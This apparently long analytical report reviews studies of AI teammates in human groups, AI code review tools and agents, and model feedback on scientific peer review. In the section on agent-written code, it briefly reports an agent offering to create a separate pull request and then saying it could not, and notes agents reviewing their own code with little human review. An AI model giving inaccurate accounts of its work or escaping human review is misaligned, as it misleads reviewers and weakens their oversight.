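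In the second experiment, 20 real teams (69 people in total) spent 40 minutes on video working out which rules made a set of treasure chests "cursed". A voice assistant called the Puzzle Master played recorded messages at fixed intervals. Some teams got useful hints and others got useless or misleading ones, in either a human or a robotic voice.

To measure shared vocabulary, the researchers tracked what each team called the objects in the puzzle. If a team switched from "diamonds" to "gems" just after the assistant said "gems", they counted it as spillover, provided the team's other terms didn't change at the same time. The table shows the regression's estimates of how much more often teams used the assistant's terms for the main parts of the puzzle after it spoke.

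| Voice | Hints | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Useful | +15 |
| Human | Useless or misleading | +11 |
| Robotic | Useful | +6 |
| Robotic | Useless or misleading | −1 |

Riedl and colleagues write that teams given bad hints resisted the assistant's main terms, but the estimates support this only for the robotic voice. Teams also talked more about what the assistant had just mentioned. This is unsurprising for a hint, but in a review it would mean that a team talks more about variable names when the model comments on them.

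The researchers measured cohesion by counting pronouns, since people who feel like a group tend to say "we". Teams that heard bad hints in a human voice rarely said it. Teams that heard them in a robotic voice seemed the most cohesive, perhaps because it is easy to unite against an obvious machine. But each condition had only five teams, and the counts were added up across them, so one or two talkative teams could have produced the pattern. A survey also asked how much members agreed on strategy. The reported test statistic (F = 5.5) would normally give a p-value of about 0.002, not the published 0.041, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong.

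Every team had an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether having one makes a team more or less cohesive. Although 77% of participants said they did not regard the assistant as a member of the team, it still affected the words they used with one another. This suggests that the dispute over the word "teammate" matters less here than one might expect.

### An AI in place of a third person

Nixon's research group, which built Alex Ivy, compared teams with and without an AI in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published in July 2026. The consultant Graffius (2026) describes the design in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. Sixteen teams had two students and an AI, and 17 had three students. Each team had 18 minutes to discuss by text a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI, called Clever Lamarr, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model.

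The AI teammate, Clever Lamarr, talked the most and added the least new information. Students who worked with it responded less to one another than students in all-human teams, and they reported lower belonging and status. The difference appeared almost immediately. Students felt less valued the more the AI dominated a conversation.

The mixed teams also had fewer humans than the all-human teams, so the AI may not be what pushed the students apart. A student who divides ten replies evenly between two teammates sends all ten to people in an all-human team but only five in a mixed team, even though her behavior is the same. The researchers used measures per student, which should remove some of this effect. But these measures can't correct for having one human teammate instead of two, which could lower belonging even if the AI were silent.

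Whether this is a flaw depends on what a team wants to know. The comparison would be roughly right if the shop replaced Ines with a model. If the shop kept both Tomas and Ines and added a model, the experiment would need to compare the same people with and without the model, which it didn't do.

Researchers keep choosing groups of two humans and one AI for a practical reason. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), which uses the same arrangement, argues that one person with an AI can slip into just asking and answering questions, while groups of four tend to split up and let members loaf. Comparing these trios with groups of two and three humans would separate the drawbacks of gaining an AI from those of losing a colleague.

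The sample is also small. Thirty-three teams are enough to detect a large effect but not to estimate its size well, and Graffius notes that the AI teams included only three men. The researchers did not vary how much the AI talked. The AI may have made students feel less valued by dominating the conversation, but students who already felt left out may also have written less, giving the AI a larger share of it.

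An earlier experiment from the same university, *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), found no comparable drop. In it, 37 teams of two students and a GPT-4 agent, and 37 teams of three students, ranked 15 items by their value for surviving a crash. Students working with the AI were slightly more responsive than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (0.092 against 0.08 on the study's scale, p = 0.19). Students with the AI also used more words about social matters. The two studies may not conflict, because the responsiveness measure seems to include responses to the AI as well as to the other student. If so, it could stay level even if the students responded less to each other.

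Choi and colleagues did find a division of labour. The AI proposed how to sort the items, set priorities and repeatedly asked whether everyone agreed. Its messages were more repetitive than the students' and about three times as long, although it had been instructed to keep them short. The researchers call this "socially detached", meaning that the AI was highly active but mostly pursued its own line of thought. When a student in one team celebrated the finished list with the slang word "fire", the AI took the word literally and replied that fire can't burn on the moon.

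Students usually recognised the AI by the tone and length of its messages, and then began treating it like a secretary, asking it to repeat the list or confirm a choice. Many of their own contributions shrank to brief agreement. A newer model than GPT-4 might write less and recognise slang, but if it also planned well, it could take over the planning even more easily, because people would have less reason to push back.

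### Supportive and contrarian personas

How an AI talks can affect a group even if nobody knows it is there. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into groups of three for ten-minute text discussions. Some groups were entirely human, and others contained one or two AI members. The AI either encouraged others and looked for consensus (supportive) or questioned and disagreed (contrarian). Everyone appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and the researchers revealed the AI only at the end.

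Participants had a limited ability to tell which teammates were AI. Contrarian AI teammates lowered people's psychological safety, the belief that they can take risks in the group without being embarrassed or punished. They also lowered the quality of the discussion, as judged by outside raters. Supportive AI teammates improved the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for how well each person spotted the AI.

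The contrarian result matters for a team that wants a model to act as a devil's advocate. The hiring facilitator objected to quick agreement, and its groups did better overall. A reviewer that objects constantly might instead make Ines reluctant to ask a question she fears is stupid. But a contrarian human might have the same effect. None of the all-human groups included someone told to be contrarian, so the experiment is evidence of harm from a contrarian manner, not from being a machine.

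It also covers more than relations between humans. By the paper's counts, 266 of the 905 participants were in groups with two AI members and no other humans, so if they reported feeling unsafe, it could not have been with a human colleague in the group.

### Five weeks with Alex Ivy

All these conversations lasted well under an hour. Nixon and colleagues followed 17 student teams over five weekly sessions of about ten minutes each, and found that some reactions to the agent developed faster than others. Nine teams had a version of the agent, Alex Ivy, that challenged quick agreement. The other eight had a supportive version that invited quiet members to speak and pointed out overlooked contributions. The analysis left out the third session because of a technical fault.

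From the first session, students used more social words in replies to the supportive agent than to the challenging one, and this gap didn't grow. The evidence for the gap is fairly weak (p = 0.095). There is stronger evidence that students expressed less agreement and used fewer social words when replying to an agent than when replying to one another.

Students' ratings of the agent's helpfulness changed from week to week and were higher in sessions where it wrote more. Their earlier trust in AI did not predict these ratings. Adjusting ratings to an agent's behaviour resembles the calibration that automation researchers recommend, but a reviewer that posts longer comments could also be rated more helpful without being right more often.

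Students' views of their own collaboration changed more slowly. Teams with the supportive agent at first scored lower than the others on questions about whether members combined ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreements, but they scored higher by the last session (p = 0.015 for the change). Yet in every session they rated their agent less helpful than the other teams rated theirs, and some students called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man".

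The agent's invitations may have gradually taught students to include one another, or the students may have bonded over how irritating the agent was, as the teams with the bad robotic hints may have done. The second explanation has some support, because the teams that rated the agent least helpful tended to improve the most (r = 0.64). But 17 teams are too few to tell whether this correlation just reflects the difference between the two versions of the agent.

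The researchers also revised both versions after the first session. They argue that this doesn't bias the comparison because the revisions were symmetrical. But the same revision could help one role more than the other, and the supportive teams' low starting point comes from the first session, before the revisions.

Even so, the study is a good reason to distrust conclusions from one session. The challenging agent would have looked better for teamwork in the first week and worse in the last. The social harm that appeared within 18 minutes might fade as students learn to ignore a talkative AI, or grow as they get used to leaving the conversation to it. We can't tell which from the five-week study, since it had no all-human teams.

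### One human and one AI

In a much larger experiment, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) found clear benefits from working with an AI. It randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or a GPT-4o agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures, but only a human could submit an advertisement.

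People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs. The share of their messages about the task was 9 percentage points higher, and the share of social and emotional messages was about 11 points lower. They also left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs.

People working with an AI produced 50% more advertisements per person than people working in human pairs. A human pair still produced more in total because it had two people. The paper's totals imply about 5.8 advertisements from one person with an AI and 7.7 from two people together, so the AI was a partial substitute for a colleague.

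Independent raters scored the AI pairs' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their pictures 0.14 points lower. The AI pairs' texts were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of pair performed about equally well.

The experiment can't show how an AI changes relations between colleagues, since each AI pair had only one human. Making less small talk may be sensible with a partner that has no feelings to hurt, but the results from human pairs give some reason to worry about people carrying this habit over to colleagues. In human pairs, an extra 10 percentage points of social and emotional messages went with about 0.4 more advertisements per person, whereas with an AI partner there was almost no difference. Ju and Aral didn't assign people to be sociable, so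 pairs that worked well may simply have been friendlier.

Participants didn't learn whether their partner was a human or an AI until afterwards. Ju and Aral count 94.5% of those with an AI partner as having recognised it, which seems much higher than the limited detection that Yan and colleagues report. Participants in Ju and Aral's study had more time and only one partner to judge. The scoring also raised the figure, because anyone who chose the middle of the scale counted as believing that their partner was an AI. The same rule counts about 43% of those with a human partner as having failed to recognise a human. Once people know that AI may be present, they can start to doubt their human colleagues too.

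### What a review loses when colleagues talk less

None of these experiments followed a team through a review, so any link between less conversation and missed faults is an inference. The most worrying possibility is that people keep their doubts to themselves. Ines may half remember that the support firm can read the log, but not be sure enough to leave a formal comment. She might mention it to Tomas in passing, but not in a thread that a model has already filled with confident points.

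Yan and colleagues show that one member's manner can lower psychological safety, and Ju and Aral cite older research that links psychological safety to admitting errors and proposing untested ideas. Whether a reviewer account makes people hold back real doubts remains untested. In the experiments on host cities and professors, models got people to share more of what they knew, which gives some reason for optimism. But those models had instructions to draw people out, while Clever Lamarr was supposed to be a peer and took up much of the conversation itself. The effect on colleagues may therefore depend more on the model's role than on its presence.

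Colleagues may also stop passing knowledge to one another. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial with undergraduates, members of all-human teams reported more mutual learning and more inclusive consideration of ideas than members of teams with an AI. The mutual learning is close to what Ines gained from her question about the gift-card line, though these reports reflect what students thought they had learned, not what they could later do.

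*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) summarises a 2021 finding by Fügener and colleagues that AI advice made people more accurate but reduced unique human knowledge, meaning what people could contribute that the AI could not. Small groups gained from the advice, while larger groups could do worse. This makes sense if a large group's main advantage is that its members know different things. If Tomas and Ines both come to see the code as the model does, the shop benefits less from having both of them.

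Private use of a model can also cause problems between colleagues. *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (2026) reports that programming teams did worse when members misjudged from the start how much their partners relied on AI. Most members seem to have assumed that their partners used it as they did, and working together in person barely corrected this. The misjudgement may not have caused the worse performance, since poor coordination could lead to both. It could still matter in a review. If Ines reads every line herself and assumes that Tomas does too, she may give his approval too much weight.

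When a model prompts people to help one another, the recipient may doubt that the help is sincere. In *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one participant said that a teammate's help could feel "inauthentic" if the recipient later learned that an AI had prompted it. Another would have wondered why the person who needed help hadn't asked directly. Both were responding to imagined scenarios, and people might mind less at work. But if Mara suspects that Ines asked about the gift cards only because a model told her to, Mara may give a short answer and think no more about it.

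A manager may also decide that the second person is unnecessary. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that at Procter & Gamble, one professional with AI matched the performance of a pair without it. That could be a good reason to assign one person instead of two to a single product proposal. If the shop kept only Tomas as a reviewer, he would still know what the gift-card line is for, but Ines would have no occasion to ask him about it.

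## What happens to code review when a model comments on the change?

Whether the shop could manage with Tomas alone depends partly on what he would still find in a change after a model had commented on it. Experiments can test this directly because researchers can plant faults in code and count how many the reviewers catch. Records from real projects cover far more reviews, but nobody knows how many faults that code contained, so the records only show how people responded to the comments.

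### An experiment with planted faults

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers, 28 of them professionals, to review small programs such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 faults across 12 programs. About 30% of the faults made a program do the wrong thing, and the rest made its code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it.

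The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they started from scratch. In the second, they received a draft review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, the draft listed every planted fault and nothing else. The researchers wrote that draft themselves and used ChatGPT to rephrase it, but told the developers it was generated automatically. GPT-4 is now old, so the experiment is mainly useful as evidence of how reviewers behave.

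| Average per review, unless stated | From scratch | GPT-4's draft | Perfect draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the draft | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Draft issues the reviewer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

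Tufano and colleagues report that reviewers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average, but 7.1 issues kept out of 8.8 is 81%. Both figures could be right if reviewers cut a larger share of the issues from long drafts than from short ones, since the average of their individual percentages would then be higher than the overall share. The researchers didn't sort GPT-4's comments into right and wrong ones, so we don't know how many commission errors the reviewers made.

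GPT-4's draft made the final reviews longer, mostly with minor points. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the other problems that people found when reviewing from scratch averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other comments averaged 1.6. The two raters often differed by a point, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little. GPT-4 also missed some serious faults, including one in a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

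The reviewers seem to have found only about one in seven of the faults that GPT-4 missed. Its drafts identified 42% of the planted faults on average, and the reviewers ended up with about 50%. If they had found half of the remaining 58%, as they did when they worked from scratch, they would have ended up with 71%. The one-in-seven estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median. The faults GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to spot, in which case inattention explains only part of the shortfall.

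The experiment was also small. Its regression implies that GPT-4's draft could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted fault. If reviewers found half the faults without the draft, they could have found anywhere from about a third to two-thirds with it. The result therefore doesn't prove that the draft was useless against serious faults, and Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few reviews.

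There is clearer evidence that the draft steered reviewers' attention. Reviewers who worked from scratch commented on 484 different lines of code between them, compared with 371 for those who had GPT-4's draft. In one program the researchers use as an illustration, three reviewers working from scratch raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, while three reviewers with the draft raised three such issues. Individual reviews covered a similar number of lines in every condition, so the total was lower because reviewers with a draft overlapped more in the lines they commented on, and a second reviewer adds least when both comment on the same code.

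File order and existing comments can also steer a reviewer. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment in which 106 people were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. In another, with 85 people, comments already on the page helped reviewers find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Steering can therefore help if it directs reviewers to the right places, as it did with the perfect draft.

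Even the perfect draft didn't save time, because the developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Reviews with drafts took longer on average, but times varied so much that this could be chance. More worryingly, all three groups felt about equally sure of their reviews, although reviewers with the perfect draft usually reported every planted fault and the others typically reported half. Mara therefore can't infer much about what Tomas missed in a review from how confident he says he is.

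### A bot at an appliance maker

At Beko, a multinational maker of home appliances, a bot built on GPT-4 began commenting on pull requests in late 2023. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,335 pull requests from three of the company's projects, 1,568 of them from after the bot was introduced. Some of the researchers work at Beko.

The company later required authors to label how they had dealt with each comment. They marked 73.8% of 1,408 bot comments as resolved, a label meant for suggestions they had implemented. The share ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another. Cihan and colleagues warn that some developers may have chosen this label for comments they hadn't acted on.

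Pull requests took longer to close after the bot arrived, but the projects differed a great deal:

| Project | Average time to close, before and after | Human comments per pull request, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 48 min, 4 h 38 min | 0.14, 0.29 |
| 2 | 6 h 6 min, 3 h 7 min | 0.37, 0.08 |
| 3 | 20 h 22 min, 30 h 51 min | 0.50, 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min, 8 h 20 min | 0.31, 0.28 |

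The extra time may have gone into fixing problems the bot found. But the study had no comparison group without the bot, so anything else that changed at Beko over those months could also have affected the times.

In Project 2, people left almost 80% fewer comments after the bot was introduced, and pull requests closed in half the time. The bot may have dealt with the simple problems and left reviewers little to add, or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Nobody counted the bugs that got through, so the records fit either explanation. One developer at Beko feared the second, saying that reviewers might assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it", which would lead to omission errors.

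Of the 22 developers who answered a general survey, 14 thought the bot had slightly improved code quality. They could be right even if reviewers became less careful, because a bot that catches typing errors and forgotten test code can improve most changes while the team misses a rarer fault.

### How developers respond in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and usually their reviews too. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 conversations about particular pieces of code from 300 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review their work. AI agents started 56% of these conversations. (An agent, in this context, is a model that can explore a project and use its tools, as well as comment.)

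Some comments came with replacement code that the author could apply directly. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 such suggestions from agents, compared with 56.5% of the 25,673 from people. A suggestion counted as adopted if the merged code was closer to it than to the original.

Agents and people often comment on different things, but the gap remains when they comment on the same kind of issue. Developers adopted 16.7% of agents' suggestions about defects and 53.7% of people's, and the figures for general improvements were similar. A bigger difference may be when they offer code. Agents included replacement code in 57% of the conversations they started, and people in 21%. A colleague who takes the trouble to write out a fix is probably fairly sure that the author will want it.

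Based on the percentages, developers adopted about 14,600 suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people. But agents also made about 73,000 suggestions that developers didn't adopt, compared with 11,000 from people.

Many suggestions that developers did not adopt were still useful. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 such suggestions from agents and found that 28.7% were incorrect, but in another 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem in a different way. If the model had offered Mara a clumsy fix for the date test and she had written a better one, its comment would have helped her, but the suggestion would count as a failure in the adoption rate.

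More than 95% of the agents' comments were about defects or improvements, while 31% of people's comments on a colleague's code were attempts to understand it. Ines asked this kind of question about the gift-card line, and reviewers would probably ask far fewer of them in a project that replaced its human reviewers with agents.

A third set of records shows more acceptance. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. The paper gives inconsistent dates for its data, so it is hard to tell which versions of the agents wrote the comments.

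"Resolved" is only a rough measure of whether developers accepted a comment here. Anyone working on the project can close a thread, including someone who thinks the comment is wrong. Developers also accept comments without closing the thread. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied, and in 114 of them (24%) the developer had agreed with the agent or dealt with the problem.

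The same discussions contain many real examples of the gift-card mistake. The most common reason for rejecting a comment was that the code was deliberate. In one case, an agent suggested handling an empty value gracefully, and the developer explained that the team wanted the program to fail at that point. Experienced contributors gave this kind of reason in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for occasional contributors. Occasional contributors accepted the comment more often (32% compared with 19%).

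This is what we would expect if people need to know a project well to recognise bad advice about it, as Tomas did with the gift-card line. But these discussions are a small and unusual sample. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 got any reply, and developers may have replied mainly to the ones that annoyed them. (One of them told Copilot to go home because it was drunk, which gave the paper its title.)

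Comments with ready-made code were also resolved more often (75.5%) than those without it (64.6%). Ready-made code takes less effort to apply, whether or not it is correct, so the agents' tendency to include it may increase over-reliance as well as useful changes.

### Why the acceptance rates differ so much

At first sight, these studies contradict one another. Developers seem to accept nearly everything in the experiment and very little on GitHub. But each study counted something different:

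| Study | What counted as acceptance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | The reviewer left the model's issue in the final review | 81% or 89% |
| Cihan and colleagues | The author labelled the comment as resolved | 73.8% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 55% to 73%, depending on the agent |
| Zhong and colleagues | Code close to the agent's suggestion ended up in the merged program | 16.6% |

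The rates also depend on what happens if people do nothing. In the experiment, GPT-4's comments stayed in the review unless the reviewer deleted them. Reviewers lost nothing by keeping a doubtful comment, because the author would have to deal with it. On GitHub, a suggestion has no effect unless someone applies it, and whoever applies it has to deal with any problems it causes.

Suppose a model suggests adding an explanatory comment above Mara's date test. If Tomas were editing the model's draft, he would probably leave the comment in because it does no harm. If Mara saw the same suggestion from a bot on her pull request, she would probably ignore it because the code is clear enough. His response would count as acceptance and hers as rejection, although both think the comment is harmless and unimportant.

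Experience with the bot could widen the gap. The developers in the experiment saw only one review by GPT-4, while people who work on a project every day learn how often its bot raises false alarms. As the interviews at WirelessCar suggested, they may then start to ignore it. (An adoption rate can also become a signal for training the model, so it matters what the rate really measures.)

### What the records leave out

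Developers can rely too much on agents even when they reject most of their suggestions. In the 300 projects, developers adopted roughly 14,600 agent suggestions, or one in six, and nobody knows how many of those were wrong. If 5% were, the projects merged about 730 mistakes on an agent's advice. Zhong and colleagues did measure how adopted suggestions changed the code. Those from agents added about a quarter of a line on average, compared with less than a tenth of a line for those from people, and made the code slightly more complex. But longer code isn't necessarily worse, and these measures don't detect bugs.

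Omission errors are even harder to find in the records. Tomas might dismiss every comment the model makes and still skip the log because the model raised no concern about privacy. The adoption rate would then be zero, and his over-reliance would not show up until a customer complained. The experiment could detect these errors only because the researchers knew where the faults were.

When an agent started a conversation about human-written or agent-written code, the conversation ended with the agent's first comment about 85% to 87% of the time. We can learn little from the lack of a reply, because the code's author may have made the change without replying, decided against it, or never read the comment.

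The field data are therefore consistent with the experiment. They show that developers often reject an agent's suggestions, while the experiment suggests that an agent's comments narrow where people look, and both can be true of the same reviewer.

### How many bugs current agents find

Agents have improved a lot since the experiment with GPT-4. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a test built from bugs that people had found and fixed in real projects. (A "lights-off" factory is one in which AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.) The public part has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change went live, and in the other half, the bug got through and someone reported it later.

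An agent receives the project as it was when the author submitted the change, without any hint that it contains a bug. It writes a review and ranks its findings by severity. Three language models then judge whether any of the top five findings matches the known bug. The best agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and caught 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, five months older, caught 47.7%.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 pull requests from two private code bases at a large company. In the public projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the private ones. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, of the project, or of what happens when the program runs. This difference in how many bugs were visible explained only about a fifth of the drop. Models may also have seen some of the public code in training, but they can't have seen the private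 code.

The shop's log belongs in the harder group because an agent would have to look beyond Mara's forty lines to learn that an outside firm can read the log. Agents also did worse on larger changes, on changes meant to fix a bug, and on problems that made a program awkward to use.

Agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. Sometimes they believed the author's account of the code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a note in the code and the pull request description both stated what the code was meant to do. A human reviewer reads the same description. If Mara wrote that her code accepts returns up to and including day fourteen when it doesn't, she could mislead both Tomas and the model, and neither would correct the other.

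Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure comes from arithmetic, since nobody actually reviewed the changes with the agent's help. By design, people caught all the bugs in the first half of the test and none in the second. The agent caught 64.2% of the second half, so the total is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

This assumes that the reviewers would still have caught everything they caught without the agent, which the experiment with GPT-4 gives some reason to doubt. If they had relied on the agent so completely that they caught only what it flagged, the total would have been 71.9%.

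A team that relied completely on the agent would still catch more than the 50% of bugs that people caught alone. That doesn't mean the team can stop reading the code, because CRBugBench doesn't count false alarms. The best agent listed about six findings per pull request, and the test checked for only one known bug. A team would have to decide which of the other findings were real. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed, which may be the hardest for both people and models to find.

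People were better than agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs. The agents' strength with severe bugs is a change from GPT-4, whose additional comments were mostly minor. However, the finding that a draft review narrows attention is about human reviewers, and a better model gives them more reason to look only at the code it flags.

### Why a better model's mistakes are harder to notice

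Reviewers learn what a model misses by occasionally finding a bug it failed to flag. Suppose one pull request in ten contains a serious bug. Based on the public results, the older agent would miss one about every 19 pull requests and the newer one about every 36. A reviewer would therefore go through almost twice as many pull requests between chances to notice a miss. If the reviewer also checks less carefully in the meantime, they may overlook the next one.

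The remaining mistakes also tend to be harder to see. As agents get better at catching bugs visible in the changed lines, a larger share of what they miss will depend on facts outside those lines. Tomas could read all forty lines carefully and still not find the log problem unless he happened to know about the support firm.

Better models can still reduce the number of bugs that get through, even if people relax. In this example, the model's scores come from CRBugBench and the reviewer's are invented:

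| Bugs the model catches | Share of the rest that the reviewer catches | Bugs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 47.7% | 50% | 26.2% |
| 71.9% | 50% | 14.1% |
| 71.9% | 10% | 25.3% |

If the reviewer stays just as alert, the better model nearly halves the number of bugs that get through. If the reviewer goes from catching half of the bugs the model misses to catching a tenth, almost all of that gain disappears. The team would be worse off than before only if the reviewer caught fewer than about 7% of those bugs.

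But the total doesn't show which bugs remain. A team could end up with slightly fewer bugs overall but more leaks of customers' data, if the model tends to miss leaks that Ines used to catch. The team could also take longer to notice, because months of good reviews would have given everyone less reason to look.

### When agents write the code too

Agents now submit a great deal of code as well as reviewing it. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests in open-source projects in less than two months. Human reviewers don't have more time to match. If Tomas has an hour for reviewing and receives eight pull requests instead of four, he can spend seven and a half minutes on each instead of 15. He may then rely more on the model's comments without trusting them any more than before.

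In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in fairly popular GitHub projects (at least 100 stars) and found no recorded review for 61%. Where there was a review, it often came only from other agents. The paper's counts imply that people took part in the recorded review of 16% of all the pull requests.

Duma and colleagues caution against treating such records as a measure of human oversight. Someone may have read the code carefully without leaving a comment. The person who asked the agent for the change may also have checked it before submitting it.

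In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of those written by agents had no recorded review, compared with 35% of those written by people. People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the other group. The 61% therefore seems to be due more to which projects use agents than to how reviewers treat an agent's code.

About 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Giving an agent an instruction isn't the same as judging whether its code is right, so a count of human comments could make a team look more careful than it is.

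A lack of human comments also doesn't necessarily mean that people have handed review over to a model, since many pull requests may have had none before the model was introduced. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a report by Qodo, which makes a review agent, that 80% of pull requests get no human comments once such an agent is in use. At Beko, which built its bot on Qodo's software, people left an average of only 0.31 comments per pull request before the bot arrived, so at least 69% of pull requests had no human comment even then.

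Pull requests that only agents review are less likely to be merged than those that only people review. Among agent-written pull requests whose reviews contained comments but no formal verdict, projects merged 45.2% of the 281 reviewed only by agents and 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. Chowdhury and colleagues partly blame poor comments, because most of the comments on the abandoned pull requests contained no keywords for serious problems. But they didn't check the comments on the merged ones for comparison. It is also possible that people didn't review some of these changes because nobody wanted them.

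Longer conversations don't necessarily mean closer scrutiny either. In the 300 projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, people exchanged 11.8% more comments when reviewing agent-written code than when reviewing a colleague's. In one thread, an agent offered to move part of its change into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one. Such exchanges take up time the reviewer could otherwise spend reading the code.

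A team could save that time by having an agent review the agent's work. This was still rare in the 300 projects, occurring in 928 of 278,790 conversations. In 94% of those, the agent was reviewing code it had written itself, and it would probably overlook the same problems again.

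## What happens to scientific peer review when models take part?

Scientific reviewers are short of time too. The machine-learning conference ICML received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, and several people have to read each one. In computer science, a conference paper can count as much as a journal article. Reviewers score and comment on each paper, the authors reply, and senior researchers called area chairs recommend which papers to accept.

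Models enter peer review in three ways. A model can comment on a person's review, and the reviewer decides what to change. It can write its own review, which the conference labels as a model's work. Or a reviewer can have a model write some or all of a review and submit it as their own. The labelled review makes the model a participant, because authors and reviewers see its output and know where it came from. In the other two cases the model is a tool, but the risks differ. A reviewer who gets comments on a finished review has usually read the paper, but one who submits a model's text may not have, and the area chair can't easily tell.

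### Feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

The best evidence on feedback comes from another machine-learning conference, ICLR. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looked for three faults in reviews: vague criticism, questions or misunderstandings that the paper already addressed, and unprofessional remarks. The agent was not meant to add new criticisms, and it didn't see the reviewer's scores.

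The agent made five separate calls to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, followed by automated tests:

1. Two calls each read the paper and the review and drafted feedback. Using two drafts gave more variety.
2. A third call merged the drafts.
3. A fourth, the critic, checked the feedback for accuracy and clarity and removed petty points.
4. A fifth paired each remaining point with the reviewer's comment it concerned.
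5. The tests checked that the feedback was constructive, spoke to the reviewer, did more than repeat the review and had the right format. If it failed, the whole process ran once more. After a second failure, the reviewer got nothing.

None of these tests compared the feedback with the paper, so the feedback's accuracy depended mainly on the critic. The agent also had to support any claim of a misunderstanding by quoting the passage that proved it, and it rarely made such claims. In nearly all its feedback, the agent asked for vague comments to be made more specific.

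The feedback appeared about an hour after the reviewer submitted, so reviewers had already recorded their own judgement when it arrived. The delay left time for small corrections. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the feedback. Reviewers could ignore it but couldn't discuss it with the agent.

Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews could get feedback. This gave 22,467 reviews selected for feedback and 22,364 controls. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The agent found nothing to improve in another 2,692, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the tests.

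Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% updated their review, compared with 9.4% of controls. This comparison slightly overstates the agent's effect, because the 26.6% excludes reviews the agent classified as already good enough, while the controls include such reviews. If none of the selected reviewers who got no feedback updated their review, the update rate for the whole selected group was 22.4%. Selection for feedback therefore raised the update rate by at least 13 percentage points.

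The effects on what happened next were much smaller:

| | Controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the review before authors saw it | 7 words | 21 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score in that period | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Average length of authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to them | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score after authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
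| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The average change in scores during the review period did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did the acceptance rates. However, the data are compatible with a rise in acceptance of about three percentage points, which would matter to a few hundred authors at a conference this size.

### Improvement or compliance?

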